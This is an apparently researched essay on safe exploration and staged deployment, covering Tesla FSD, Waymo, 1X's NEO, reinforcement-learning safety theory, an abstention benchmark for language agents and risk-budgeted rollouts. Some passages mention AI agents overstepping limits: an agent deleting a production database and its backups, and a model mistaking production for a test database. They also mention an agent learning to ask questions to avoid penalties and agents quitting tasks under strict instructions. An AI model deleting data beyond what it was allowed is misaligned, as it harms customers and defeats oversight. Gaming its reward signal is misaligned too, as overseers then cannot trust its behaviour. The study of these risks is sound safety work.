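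Figures for Tesla's robotaxis suggest the opposite, but they are also hard to compare. According to Electrek, the robotaxis in Austin, Texas, reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, or one per 57,000 miles. Electrek puts this at about four times the rate for human drivers in similar conditions. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Robotaxi reports can also include minor collisions that human drivers would never report to the police.

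### Ten billion miles

In January 2026, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has "a super long tail of complexity". Tesla's fleet had driven about 7.3 billion miles with FSD at the time. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reports that the chip company Nvidia had announced it was working on autonomous driving, and that Tesla's supporters replied that Nvidia was far behind in real-world training. Musk was therefore describing Tesla's lead as well as its remaining work.

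Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, but the company did not make unsupervised driving generally available to its customers. Electrek reported that Musk had by then postponed the release to the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, and that an earlier target was 6 billion miles.

Musk's figure does not specify which miles count. CleanTechnica asks whether it includes miles driven by old versions of FSD that failed constantly, whether it covers snow and low sun, and whether it depends on the car's sensors. The conditions matter because more data from familiar ones adds little. If one mile in 10,000 involved blinding glare, 10 billion miles would include a million such miles. But if drivers took over whenever the sun was low, Tesla would have few records of how FSD handles glare. Miles driven by older versions also would not be on-policy data for the current one.

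Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reached driverless service with far less real-world driving. Electrek cites Waymo's safety results over 127 million autonomous miles, just over 1% of the FSD total. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Waymo's cars also use radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) and detailed maps, and CleanTechnica reports that the company had driven more than 20 billion miles in simulation. Still, driverless service doesn't seem to depend on reaching a fixed number of real-world miles.

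### Expansion by area and condition

Waymo opens its service one area at a time. It began driverless rides for the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and was operating without drivers in ten cities when Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles. It also adds driving conditions, such as freeways, separately. Its employees began taking driverless freeway rides around Phoenix in January 2024, and the public got freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025.

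Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer airbag deployments than human drivers over 127 million miles. Like Tesla's figures, these come from the company, but Waymo's cars had no human driver to prevent or cause a crash. The distance is still too short to compare death rates precisely, since US drivers average only slightly more than one death per 100 million miles.

Self-driving cars restricted to a limited area can still encounter untested conditions. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software on about 1,200 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. In December 2025, it recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses. School buses are common in the cities Waymo serves, so the cars could fail at an ordinary task within their design domain.

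Tesla is also expanding its own robotaxi service gradually. It started in Austin in June 2025 with invited riders, a limited area and an employee monitoring each car from inside. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service there on September 3, 2026, and plans to add vehicles and locations gradually. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reported incidents and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether the allegation merits an investigation.

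Tesla lets customers use FSD across most of the country but releases robotaxis, a closely related product, city by city. One obvious reason is that an attentive driver can correct some of FSD's mistakes. Responsibility for damage may be another. Electrek points out that Waymo takes legal responsibility for its cars' driving, while Tesla does not for FSD. A robotaxi passenger is not driving, so Tesla would find it much harder to pass on the blame for a crash. The economic models predict the same pattern, because a developer that bears more of the damage should deploy less.

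Tesla's caution may also have been partly involuntary. In July 2025, Musk predicted that the robotaxi service would probably cover half the US population by the end of the year. According to CleanTechnica, the service covered none of the population by then. Tesla had wanted to expand much faster, but perhaps could not because the technology was not ready.

### Data and other motives

Tesla allowed drivers to use its driver assistance outside the stated design conditions, and continued to do so after investigators warned that more crashes would follow. It is much harder to show that Tesla did this to collect data, and neither the NTSB nor NHTSA has found that this was the reason.

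Revenue explains much of the same behaviour. Drivers will pay more for software that works on most of the roads they use, and software that didn't engage on an ordinary road would annoy them. Tesla also charges for FSD. If it wanted miles above all else, it could give the software away, although free trials and demonstration drives may serve both revenue and data collection. Cars can also record unusual roads while a person drives and the software runs in the background. Engaging FSD adds a record of the consequences of its own decisions, including when the driver corrected them.

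Tesla's managers may also sincerely believe that wide use saves lives and that each restriction would cause avoidable crashes. That belief would explain their resistance to limits even if the data were worthless. Outsiders cannot confirm it because of the weaknesses in Tesla's published rates, though those weaknesses do not show that it is false.

The data motive has probably grown. In 2016, Tesla was mainly selling an aid for highway driving. By 2026, Musk had named a mileage target for unsupervised driving, and Transport Topics reported that he thought success in autonomy would determine whether Tesla was worth a lot of money or "basically zero". Each supervised mile could therefore bring in subscription income and improve Tesla's chances of developing a far more valuable product. But Tesla was already permissive before Musk set that target, so the data motive more likely reinforced the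 policy than created it.

A clearer test would be to find decisions where these motives would lead Tesla to different choices. If Tesla paid drivers to use FSD in fog, or kept a money-losing feature because its records were useful, data would be the more likely motive. Liability would be more likely if Tesla restricted FSD wherever it had to pay for crashes. The contrast between FSD and the robotaxis is some evidence that liability influences Tesla's decisions, but it is hard to interpret because only FSD has a driver.

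### Remote operators in the home

Home robots offer developers another way to collect data in untested conditions. Homes differ so much in layout and contents that no laboratory can reproduce them all. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot that does household chores, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with US deliveries planned to begin in 2026.

If NEO cannot do a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X operator controls the robot remotely and sees through its cameras. The operator finishes the chore, and 1X gets a demonstration it can use for training. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before its launch, an operator was controlling the robot throughout. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Stern that the company could not improve the product without its customers' data.

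With Tesla's FSD, the software drives and the customer has to catch its mistakes. In a NEO session, a trained person instead controls 1X's home robot remotely, and the software learns by example. This lets 1X collect data on an unfamiliar kitchen before the software operates there on its own. One drawback for the customer is a loss of privacy, because a stranger can see inside the home. 1X said that owners would have to approve each session, and that they could blur people and put parts of the home off limits. Guests and children would have to rely on the owner to use those settings.

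## What safe exploration theory can and cannot guarantee

Theorists have found that a learner needs outside help whenever a mistake can be permanent. The help may be a person, a way to undo damage, a tested way of working, or a correct assumption about how risk changes from one situation to the next. For example, a 1X operator who takes control of a customer's robot can help because the operator already knows how to do the chore. The theorems apply to an algorithm choosing its next action, and the same logic applies to a developer choosing which permissions to grant, since both learn by trying things.

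### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which.

Suppose the learner picks action 1 with probability *p*. If action 1 leads to Heaven, the learner succeeds with probability *p*, and if action 2 does, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. The smaller of these numbers is at most one half, so no method can guarantee a higher chance of success than that. A better algorithm would not help, because it would have the same information in both cases. The learner finds out which action was right only after choosing, when it can no longer switch. If it can also do nothing, it can avoid Hell that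 way, but then it never reaches Heaven.

Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some results assume that someone periodically returns the learner to its starting point, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Still others avoid the problem less obviously, by judging the learner only on how well it acts from its current state. By that standard, an agent that has wiped a database still performs perfectly if it acts optimally afterward.

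### Agents that try everything

Even this lenient standard can be dangerous to pursue. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or permanently lose any real chance of causing it.

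If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before its actions could no longer destroy it.

The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some course of action ten times and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that has behaved identically so far but would give the maximum reward forever after an eleventh try. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop at ten, or at any other number. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least *ε*, its chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. When *ε* is 0.1%, that limit is about 37% after 1,000 tries and under 1% after 5,000.

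The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment yields near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Commercial coding agents do not meet this condition, and the theorem gives no timescale, so it doesn't predict when any real system will fail. It does show that an agent that wants to leave no possibility untested cannot stay safe in a dangerous environment.

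An agent can act sensibly without being sure to find the best action eventually. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent can repeat an action that pays 0.5 each time or test one that pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 on every step after that. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes, and it values each step 10% less than the one before. The agent should test early, because doing so raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed test at step 100, another test would be worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops testing. It may then miss the better reward forever without finding out. A developer that decides against entering a dangerous market likewise accepts that it may never learn whether entering would have been better.

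### Limits on average cost

Most researchers therefore try to limit harm during learning instead of ruling it out. Their standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost *c* and a limit *d*. The learner looks for a policy *π* that solves

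maximise E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to E[Σ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*,

where *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and action at step *t*. For a coding agent, the reward could be finished work, the cost could be the number of customer records lost, and *d* the average loss per task that the developer will tolerate. To explore safely in this sense, the learner must keep every policy it uses during training within the limit, as well as the final one.

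A limit on the average permits individual disasters. Suppose the limit *d* is an average of one lost record per task. An agent that loses one record in every task meets the limit. So does an agent that loses nothing in 999,999 tasks and a million records in the next, but a single customer may then lose all their records.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies a stricter rule called a chance constraint, which requires the total cost of a task to stay below *d* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If *d* is 100 records and *δ* is one in ten million, an agent that loses a million records once in a million tasks violates the constraint.

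The data needed to learn such a policy grows in proportion to

|*S*||*A*| × [1/((1 − *γ*)³*ε*²) + 1/((1 − *γ*)*ρ*²)].

Here |*S*||*A*| is the number of state-action combinations, *γ* is the weight on each step relative to the one before, *ε* is the acceptable loss of reward, and *ρ* is the margin by which a comparison policy stays below *δ*, the limit on failures. Because *ρ* cannot exceed *δ*, a developer who accepts a 0.1% chance of failure faces a 1/*ρ*² of at least a million for each combination, before the other factors. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

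The learner has to sample every action in every state, including the destructive ones. The guarantee covers the trained policy but not the data collection, so the method suits a simulator better than a customer's database. If the algorithm cannot certify any policy, it returns "unresolved", and the developer at least knows that it has no basis for a release.

Another way to avoid trading many small losses against one large one is to assign a cost of 1 to a catastrophic failure and 0 to anything else. The limit on average cost then becomes a limit on the probability of catastrophic failure. A limit of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 such failures in a million tasks.

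*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that a learner whose only information about safety is a signal that registers failures "must fail a few times". Until the first failure, every record shows a cost of zero, so the records can't distinguish a harmless untried action from a fatal one. The paper's method reduces the number of failures with a critic, a model trained to overestimate how dangerous each action is. The learner draws actions from its policy until the critic rates one below a danger threshold. If none of 100 draws qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest rating, because it has no option to stop. In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

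The accompanying theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of failure after every update, but the bound can be very loose. One of its terms is √(2*δ*)*γε*/(1 − *γ*)², where *δ* now measures how far an update may move the policy and *ε* is the largest change in failure risk from following the new policy for one step. With *γ* at 0.99 and *δ* at 0.01, this term is about 1,400 times *ε*. A change in risk of 0.1 percentage points would then add 140 percentage points to the bound. Unless the critic's overestimates offset the excess, the bound would be above 100% and therefore uninformative.

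### A way back

A learner can safely make mistakes that it can undo. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines safety as the ability to return to the starting state. A policy is safe at level *δ* if, when someone recalls the learner, there is a return policy that gets it back with probability at least *δ*. A novice helicopter pilot who hovers just above the ground meets this condition, because switching off the engine still gives a safe landing, but a skier who descends into a valley without a lift does not.

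For a coding agent, home could be the database as it was before the agent changed it, and the return policy could be to restore a backup. Reversing a deployment in Gans's economic model only prevents future harm, whereas restoring the backup also undoes harm already done.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that some natural definitions of safety fail. A list of permitted actions cannot ensure safety, because the same action can belong to both a safe and an unsafe policy. For example, deleting one old backup may be harmless, but deleting every backup one by one is not. Knowing that a way to recover exists is also not enough. If one of two backups is corrupt and there is only time to restore one, the agent needs to know which one works.

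Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all large cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, although it rules out some exploration that would have been safe. In their experiments, which included simulated Martian terrain, the learner still explored better than standard methods, because a learner that gets stuck collects little more data.

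The guarantee depends on the learner's beliefs about whether it can return to an earlier state. In the PocketOS incident, the agent used its access to delete both the production database and the backups. Someone who had counted on those backups would have rated that access as safe until then.

### A policy already known to be safe

A learner that already has one safe policy can start there and gradually try others. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) assumes that the learner has a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit *τ* by at least a margin *κ*. The paper's algorithm, SWEET, runs policies close to the baseline until it has an accurate enough model of what they do. It then admits other policies whose estimated cost, plus an allowance for error in the model, is still under the limit. It runs the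 admitted policy whose effects are most uncertain, and the new data lets it admit more policies.

With high probability, every policy that SWEET uses while exploring keeps its expected cost within the limit. The paper calls this "zero constraint violation". If the expected cost is the chance of destroying a table in each task and the limit is 1%, 1,000 exploratory tasks could still destroy about ten tables without violating the constraint.

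The title's claim that safety costs almost nothing in data also needs qualification. When only the exploration has to be safe, the number of tasks required grows in proportion to

(1/*Δ*²) × (1/*ε*² + 1/*κ*²),

where *ε* is the acceptable loss of reward and *Δ* is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. The extra cost is a constant factor only if *Δ* and *κ* are fixed. Since costs cannot be negative, *Δ* is never larger than the limit itself, so a limit of 1% makes 1/*Δ*² at least 10,000. With a baseline cost of 0.8%, 1/*κ*² is 250,000, and with a baseline cost of 0.9% it is a million. The formula is an upper bound, and a better algorithm might need less, but this one needs most data where the limit is strict and the baseline only just meets it.

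Relying on a baseline can also reduce reward during learning. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) describes a learner that returns to the baseline at the start of every training period, then runs an improved policy for longer each time. It chooses the improved policy using optimistic estimates of unknown rewards and pessimistic estimates of unknown costs. Total lost reward grows at most in proportion to about *T*^0.75 over *T* steps, so halving the guaranteed average loss per step takes about 16 times as many steps. The method also requires advance knowledge of how likely each action is to lead to each next state. This may be reasonable for a rover whose engineers know how it moves but not which ground is hazardous. It is much less reasonable for an agent working with software that other people keep changing.

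*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement of known transitions. The method starts with an approximate model of the system, perhaps from a simulator, and a bound on the model's error. It assumes that at least one policy is safe in every version of the system within that bound. The algorithm samples many of these versions and uses only policies that are safe in all the sampled versions. With high probability, the expected safety penalty stays under its allowed limit throughout learning. The method worked both in simulation and on real robots.

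The guarantee holds only if at least one of the sampled versions is close to the real system. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system's state. If the bound on the model's error is 2 in the paper's units, and the developer wants 95% confidence, the guarantee requires at least 66,000 samples for a system with five such quantities and about 1.5 billion for one with ten. These figures leave out a term that would raise them. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, and they also built a version with neural networks for larger problems. Their proof covers a different kind of statistical model, so it does not apply when a developer uses the neural-network version on a large system.

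### Smoothness and the SafeOpt step

A learner can also infer that an untried setting is safe because it is close to a tried one. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this idea to tune settings such as those of a robot's controller. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends it to several safety limits at once. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that the user has to supply a set of settings already known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant *L*, which is the most the safety score can change per unit of distance between settings.

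From its measurements, SafeOpt calculates a lower bound *l*(*x*) on the score at each tested setting *x*. The pseudocode in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) then certifies a new setting *x*′ if

*l*(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*,

where *h* is the lowest acceptable score.

Suppose the score at *x* is at least 0.6 above the limit and *L* is 2. Within 0.3 of *x*, the score can fall by at most 0.6, so SafeOpt can certify every setting in that range as safe. A setting 0.4 away could score 0.2 below the limit, so it remains excluded, even though it may be safe.

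SafeOpt then tests the most uncertain of the certified settings that might be the best or might help to enlarge the safe set. If it tests the point 0.3 away and finds a score at least 0.4 above the limit, it can certify another 0.2 in the same direction. A score only 0.02 above the limit would let it certify another 0.01. The steps get shorter as scores approach the limit, which would not happen under a fixed schedule for expanding access.

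The guarantee depends on the value chosen for *L*. If the true value is 4, the score at a distance of 0.3 could be 0.6 below the limit, and SafeOpt would have certified an unsafe setting. A cautious user who set *L* to 20 would reduce the first step from 0.3 to 0.03. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the worst-case *L* is typically so large that it prevents the safe set from expanding. Some popular variants of SafeOpt compute the safe set from the statistical model's error estimates instead of *L*.

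SafeOpt also gives up some reward. It cannot cross an unsafe gap, so it never reaches the best settings if they lie on the far side. It also uses tests to enlarge the safe set in every direction, including those already known to be worse. Above all, the space to explore grows quickly with the number of settings being tuned. Ten points spaced 0.3 apart cover a line of length 3, but a ten-dimensional grid with the same spacing has ten billion points. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization* therefore searches along one line at a time, where the safe set is an interval with two ends to extend.

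### Asking a mentor

A mentor can tell a learner what to do without the learner having to try the wrong action. This seems to solve the Heaven or Hell problem, but only if the learner knows when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general a learner must keep asking at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe, even if the mentor never makes a mistake.

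The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the learner has asked about a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. In this construction, each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of only one in 40,000, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about one in 77,000.

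A learner can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, a condition Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Their algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction if it has received the same advice in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. Over a long enough period, both the learner's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

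The 2025 work on irreversible dynamics by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an environment where mistakes can be permanent and there are no resets. The learner's average reward approaches the mentor's. The learner needs no prior knowledge of the environment, and it only has to observe the mentor's answers, not rewards or failures.

The guarantee requires asking questions. The bound on the number of questions in *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows this bound for a million steps, ignoring constants.

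| Dimensions | Growth in questions | Questions in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*^0.75 | 32,000 |
| 2 | *T*^0.83 | 100,000 |
| 10 | *T*^0.955 | 534,000 |
| 100 | *T*^0.995 | 934,000 |

The share of questions falls towards zero in every row, but with 100 dimensions it falls so slowly that the mentor would be answering almost constantly. An actual learner might ask less often, since the figures come from a worst-case bound.

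All these guarantees compare the learner with its mentor, so a learner with a careless mentor will be careless too. Cohen and colleagues' idealised agent, Mentee, is a partial exception. It hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more that way, and plans for itself the rest of the time. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and in a simple simulated environment it did better. But Mentee weighs every computable environment, which no real computer can do exactly.

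Cohen and colleagues also distinguish a mentor who acts from one who only blocks dangerous actions. Blocking interferes less, and they prefer it where the mentor can recognise danger. But an expert may avoid a disastrous sequence of commands only because it would never occur to them, and fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. Users who approve a coding agent's actions one by one have this harder task of recognising danger, and Anthropic found that many of them eventually switch to automatic approval.

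### Declining to act

Human mentors cannot answer every question from millions of deployed agents. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask what a learner can do without a mentor if it can always abstain. In each round it either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in a familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance from that situation.

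Caution is necessary in this model but not always enough. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss from that round alone. But suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every situation is 1,000 units away from the familiar one, and *L* is 1. Committing might earn 1 each time or lose 999, and the familiar situation is consistent with both. A learner that never commits may give up 1,000 in total, while one that commits once to find out may lose 999. No algorithm can guarantee an average loss that shrinks towards zero in such conditions.

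Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm defines a trusted region around the familiar situation. It commits inside the region unless its data already shows that committing is harmful, and abstains outside. If situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss per round approaches zero. Mistakes still happen inside the region, but the distance limit bounds the loss from each one. The amount of data needed again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Liaw and Plaut consider the result most meaningful when there are few dimensions.

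Abstaining also produces no information about what committing would have done. An agent that declines every job on a live database protects customers from its mistakes, but its developer learns almost nothing about how it would have performed. The developer therefore has a reason to discourage abstention in the conditions where it wants data.

### Which assumptions hold for language agents

Language agents fit some of these assumptions much better than others, and developers can make some of them true by design.

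Of the things the theory requires, a measure of distance is the hardest to supply. Robot settings are numbers, so an engineer can measure how far apart they are, but there is no agreed measure of the distance between two programming tasks. Similarity of text is a poor guide, because the same command can be right in a test database and disastrous in production. If the agent's description of its situation left out which database it was using, the distance between those two cases would be zero but the harm would be very different, so no value of *L* would be large enough.

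Plaut and colleagues reply that the learner doesn't need to construct a perfect measure. They require only that a suitable description of the situation exists and that the learner can tell how close its current situation is to earlier ones. Agents have failed to meet even this weaker requirement, as when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. An agent that makes that mistake will judge the situation familiar and see no reason to ask for help.

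Delayed or hidden harm undermines any method that learns from measured costs. SafeOpt needs a safety score, and a constrained learner needs to know the cost of each task. If users overlook most failures, the learner can exceed its limit while its recorded costs stay below it. A security hole may produce no cost until long after training has ended. The mentor results are stronger here because the learner copies safe behaviour without having to observe the harm, but they require a mentor who would avoid writing the hole. The limit also protects only the people whose losses count as costs. If a developer counts only its customers' losses, harm to a renter whose booking disappears does not count towards the limit.

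Developers can do most about reversibility. They can undo an agent's changes to code under version control and to databases with separate, tested backups, provided that the agent has no permission to delete the version history or the backups. They cannot undo sent emails, payments or password leaks. A developer could let an agent explore freely where the earlier state can be restored and require approval for everything else, but the developer would then have the least data about irreversible actions.

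A safe baseline often exists, but it may not be very useful. An agent validated on small repositories has no known failure rate on live databases, so it cannot serve as the baseline there. Read-only access is a possible baseline because it prevents the agent from deleting anything. However, a learner that starts from reading needs some link between reading and writing before it can certify any change to the data as safe. Continual updates are another difficulty because a baseline's safety record covers only the version tested.

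Abstention is the easiest to try, because a developer can ask for it in the agent's instructions. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The user requests were harmless but left out important details. In one, a user asks the agent to give delivery access to Alice Smith, but it isn't clear which person that is. They tested each model with ordinary instructions, with instructions that mentioned it could quit, and with instructions that it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information.

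On a scale from 0 to 3, the strict instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act". The models varied widely:

| Model | Safety, ordinary instructions | Safety, strict instructions | Tasks quit under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
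| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

Some of the safety gain is automatic, since an agent that quits early has less opportunity to do damage. Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but it fell more for some models, such as GPT-4o, which dropped from 1.16 to 0.85. Every task in the test was chosen for its risks, so the results don't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work. One language model simulated the tools, and another scored the results. GPT-5 is perhaps the most encouraging case, because it was among the safest models and quit only about one task in eight.

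These results carry no guarantee like those Liaw and Plaut prove. The models relied on their own judgement about when to quit, and nobody has shown that this judgement is reliable in conditions unlike the test. Training can also distort it. Composer learned to ask questions because asking avoided the penalty for bad edits, and a reward for finished jobs could just as easily teach an agent never to quit.

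For a developer that wants data, an agent that asks for help has an advantage over one that quits. If the agent stops and an administrator makes the change to the live database, the developer gets a record of how an expert handled an unfamiliar case. The record shows a safe way to do the job, but not whether the agent would have found it.

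## How staged rollouts limit exposure and what they miss

An agent that asks for help may do less harm in each task, and its developer can also limit how many tasks it gets. In a staged rollout, the developer releases a system to a growing share of users or uses and checks the results before each increase. Software companies have long released ordinary updates this way. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) mentions two common versions. Apple's App Store can release an update over seven days on a fixed schedule, while Google's Play Console gives developers more control over the timing.

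### The steps of a rollout

In a staged rollout, the developer chooses a first group of users, decides which harms to measure and sets a limit on each. It gives the group access, waits, and compares the results with the limits. Then it expands the group, keeps it the same size or withdraws the system. Many companies pick each group at random and run every stage as an A/B test.

Suppose the coding agent would carry out a million live-database tasks a week if every customer had access. Its developer gives it to 1% of customers in the first week, 5% in the second, 25% in the third and everyone in the fourth. If the agent destroys a table once in 1,000 tasks, the first week's 10,000 tasks will cause about ten losses, and the developer can then withdraw the agent. A full release would have caused about 1,000 in the same week.

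Most of this benefit disappears if customers are slow to notice the damage. If they take four weeks to discover a missing table, the rollout will have reached everyone before the first reports arrive. By then the agent will have done 1.31 million tasks and destroyed about 1,310 tables. Each stage therefore has to last at least as long as it takes to discover the harm, which could be years for a security hole.

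A slow rollout delays improvements as well as faults. Li and colleagues say the lost benefit adds up quickly at companies that release thousands of features a year. They also say that most companies' guidelines for choosing the size of each stage are ad hoc.

### Setting each increase from a risk budget

Li and colleagues replace the rule of thumb with a calculation. The developer fixes a budget, which is the total harm it will accept over the whole rollout, and a tolerance *δ*, which is the highest acceptable chance of exhausting that budget. Let *Y*ᵢ(1) be the outcome for user *i* with the new version and *Y*ᵢ(0) the outcome with the old one. The effect of the rollout so far is

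*R* = Σ [*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)],

added up over everyone who received the new version. A negative *R* means harm. With a budget *B*, also a negative number, the rule is that *R* must stay above *B* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user, so the algorithm estimates the missing one from users who kept the old version.

The algorithm divides the tolerance among the stages. If Δₜ is the chance of exhausting the budget that the developer allows at stage *t*, the stages together must satisfy

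1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T) ≤ *δ*.

A 5% tolerance spread evenly over ten stages allows about 0.51% at each. Before every stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to predict the total harm for each possible group size and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks the largest group that keeps the chance of exhausting the budget within the stage's tolerance, Δₜ. It never gives the new version to more than half of the users in a stage, since an even split makes the comparison most precise. If no group size meets the limit, nobody gets the new version.

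In one set of conditions that the paper simulates, each stage has 500 users, the budget is 500 units of harm, and individual outcomes typically vary by about 3 units. The developer starts with almost no idea whether the update is good or bad. The formula allows only 13 users in the first group. If they do as well as everyone else, it allows 206 in the next group and 250, the maximum, in the one after. If the first 13 do worse by an average of 1 unit, the next group is about 140 instead of 206.

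The algorithm keeps going in that case because it limits only total harm, and that limit has not been reached. A developer that wants to stop as soon as an update looks worse than the old version needs an additional rule.

Li and colleagues tested the method in 5,000 simulated rollouts of each of five kinds, allowing a 5% risk of exhausting the budget. In four kinds, only about 1.2% of rollouts exhausted it, even when outcomes did not follow the bell curve that the formula assumes. In the fifth, the update became more harmful at every stage, and the risk exceeded the 5% limit. The algorithm predicts each stage from earlier ones, so it expands too far when conditions are getting worse. A company that starts with its most capable customers and admits novices later may create this pattern.

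Rare disasters cause a different problem. Suppose the new version is normally as good as the old one, but one user in 10,000 loses a database, which counts as 1,000 units of harm. The schedule above would give the update to about 2,200 people over ten stages, so there would be about a 20% chance of at least one loss. A single loss would exceed the whole budget, and the developer had accepted only a 5% chance of exceeding it. Until the first loss, the algorithm's records would contain no evidence that outcomes could vary so much.

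The method also assumes that giving one user the update does not affect other users, so the budget leaves out harm to outsiders unless the developer finds a way to measure it.

### What a clean record proves

How many successful tasks would rule out a rare disaster? If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean record as unlikely as 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

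*p* = 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure.

The next table applies this to the four-week rollout, assuming the agent destroys a table once in 100,000 tasks instead of once in 1,000.

| End of week | Share of customers | Tasks so far | Chance that a loss has occurred | Upper bound if none has |
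|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 2 | 5% | 60,000 | 45% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 25% | 310,000 | 95% | 1 in 103,000 |
| 4 | 100% | 1,310,000 | Over 99.99% | 1 in 437,000 |

The first week would probably show no failures, and the second might not either. At full release, the agent would still destroy about ten tables a week. A small first stage is good at catching common failures, but it can do little about one this rare except limit how many people are exposed to it.

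If customers report only one in ten losses, the chance of a report by the end of the third week falls from 95% to 27%. The developer would then need about three million tasks without a report to get the same bound.

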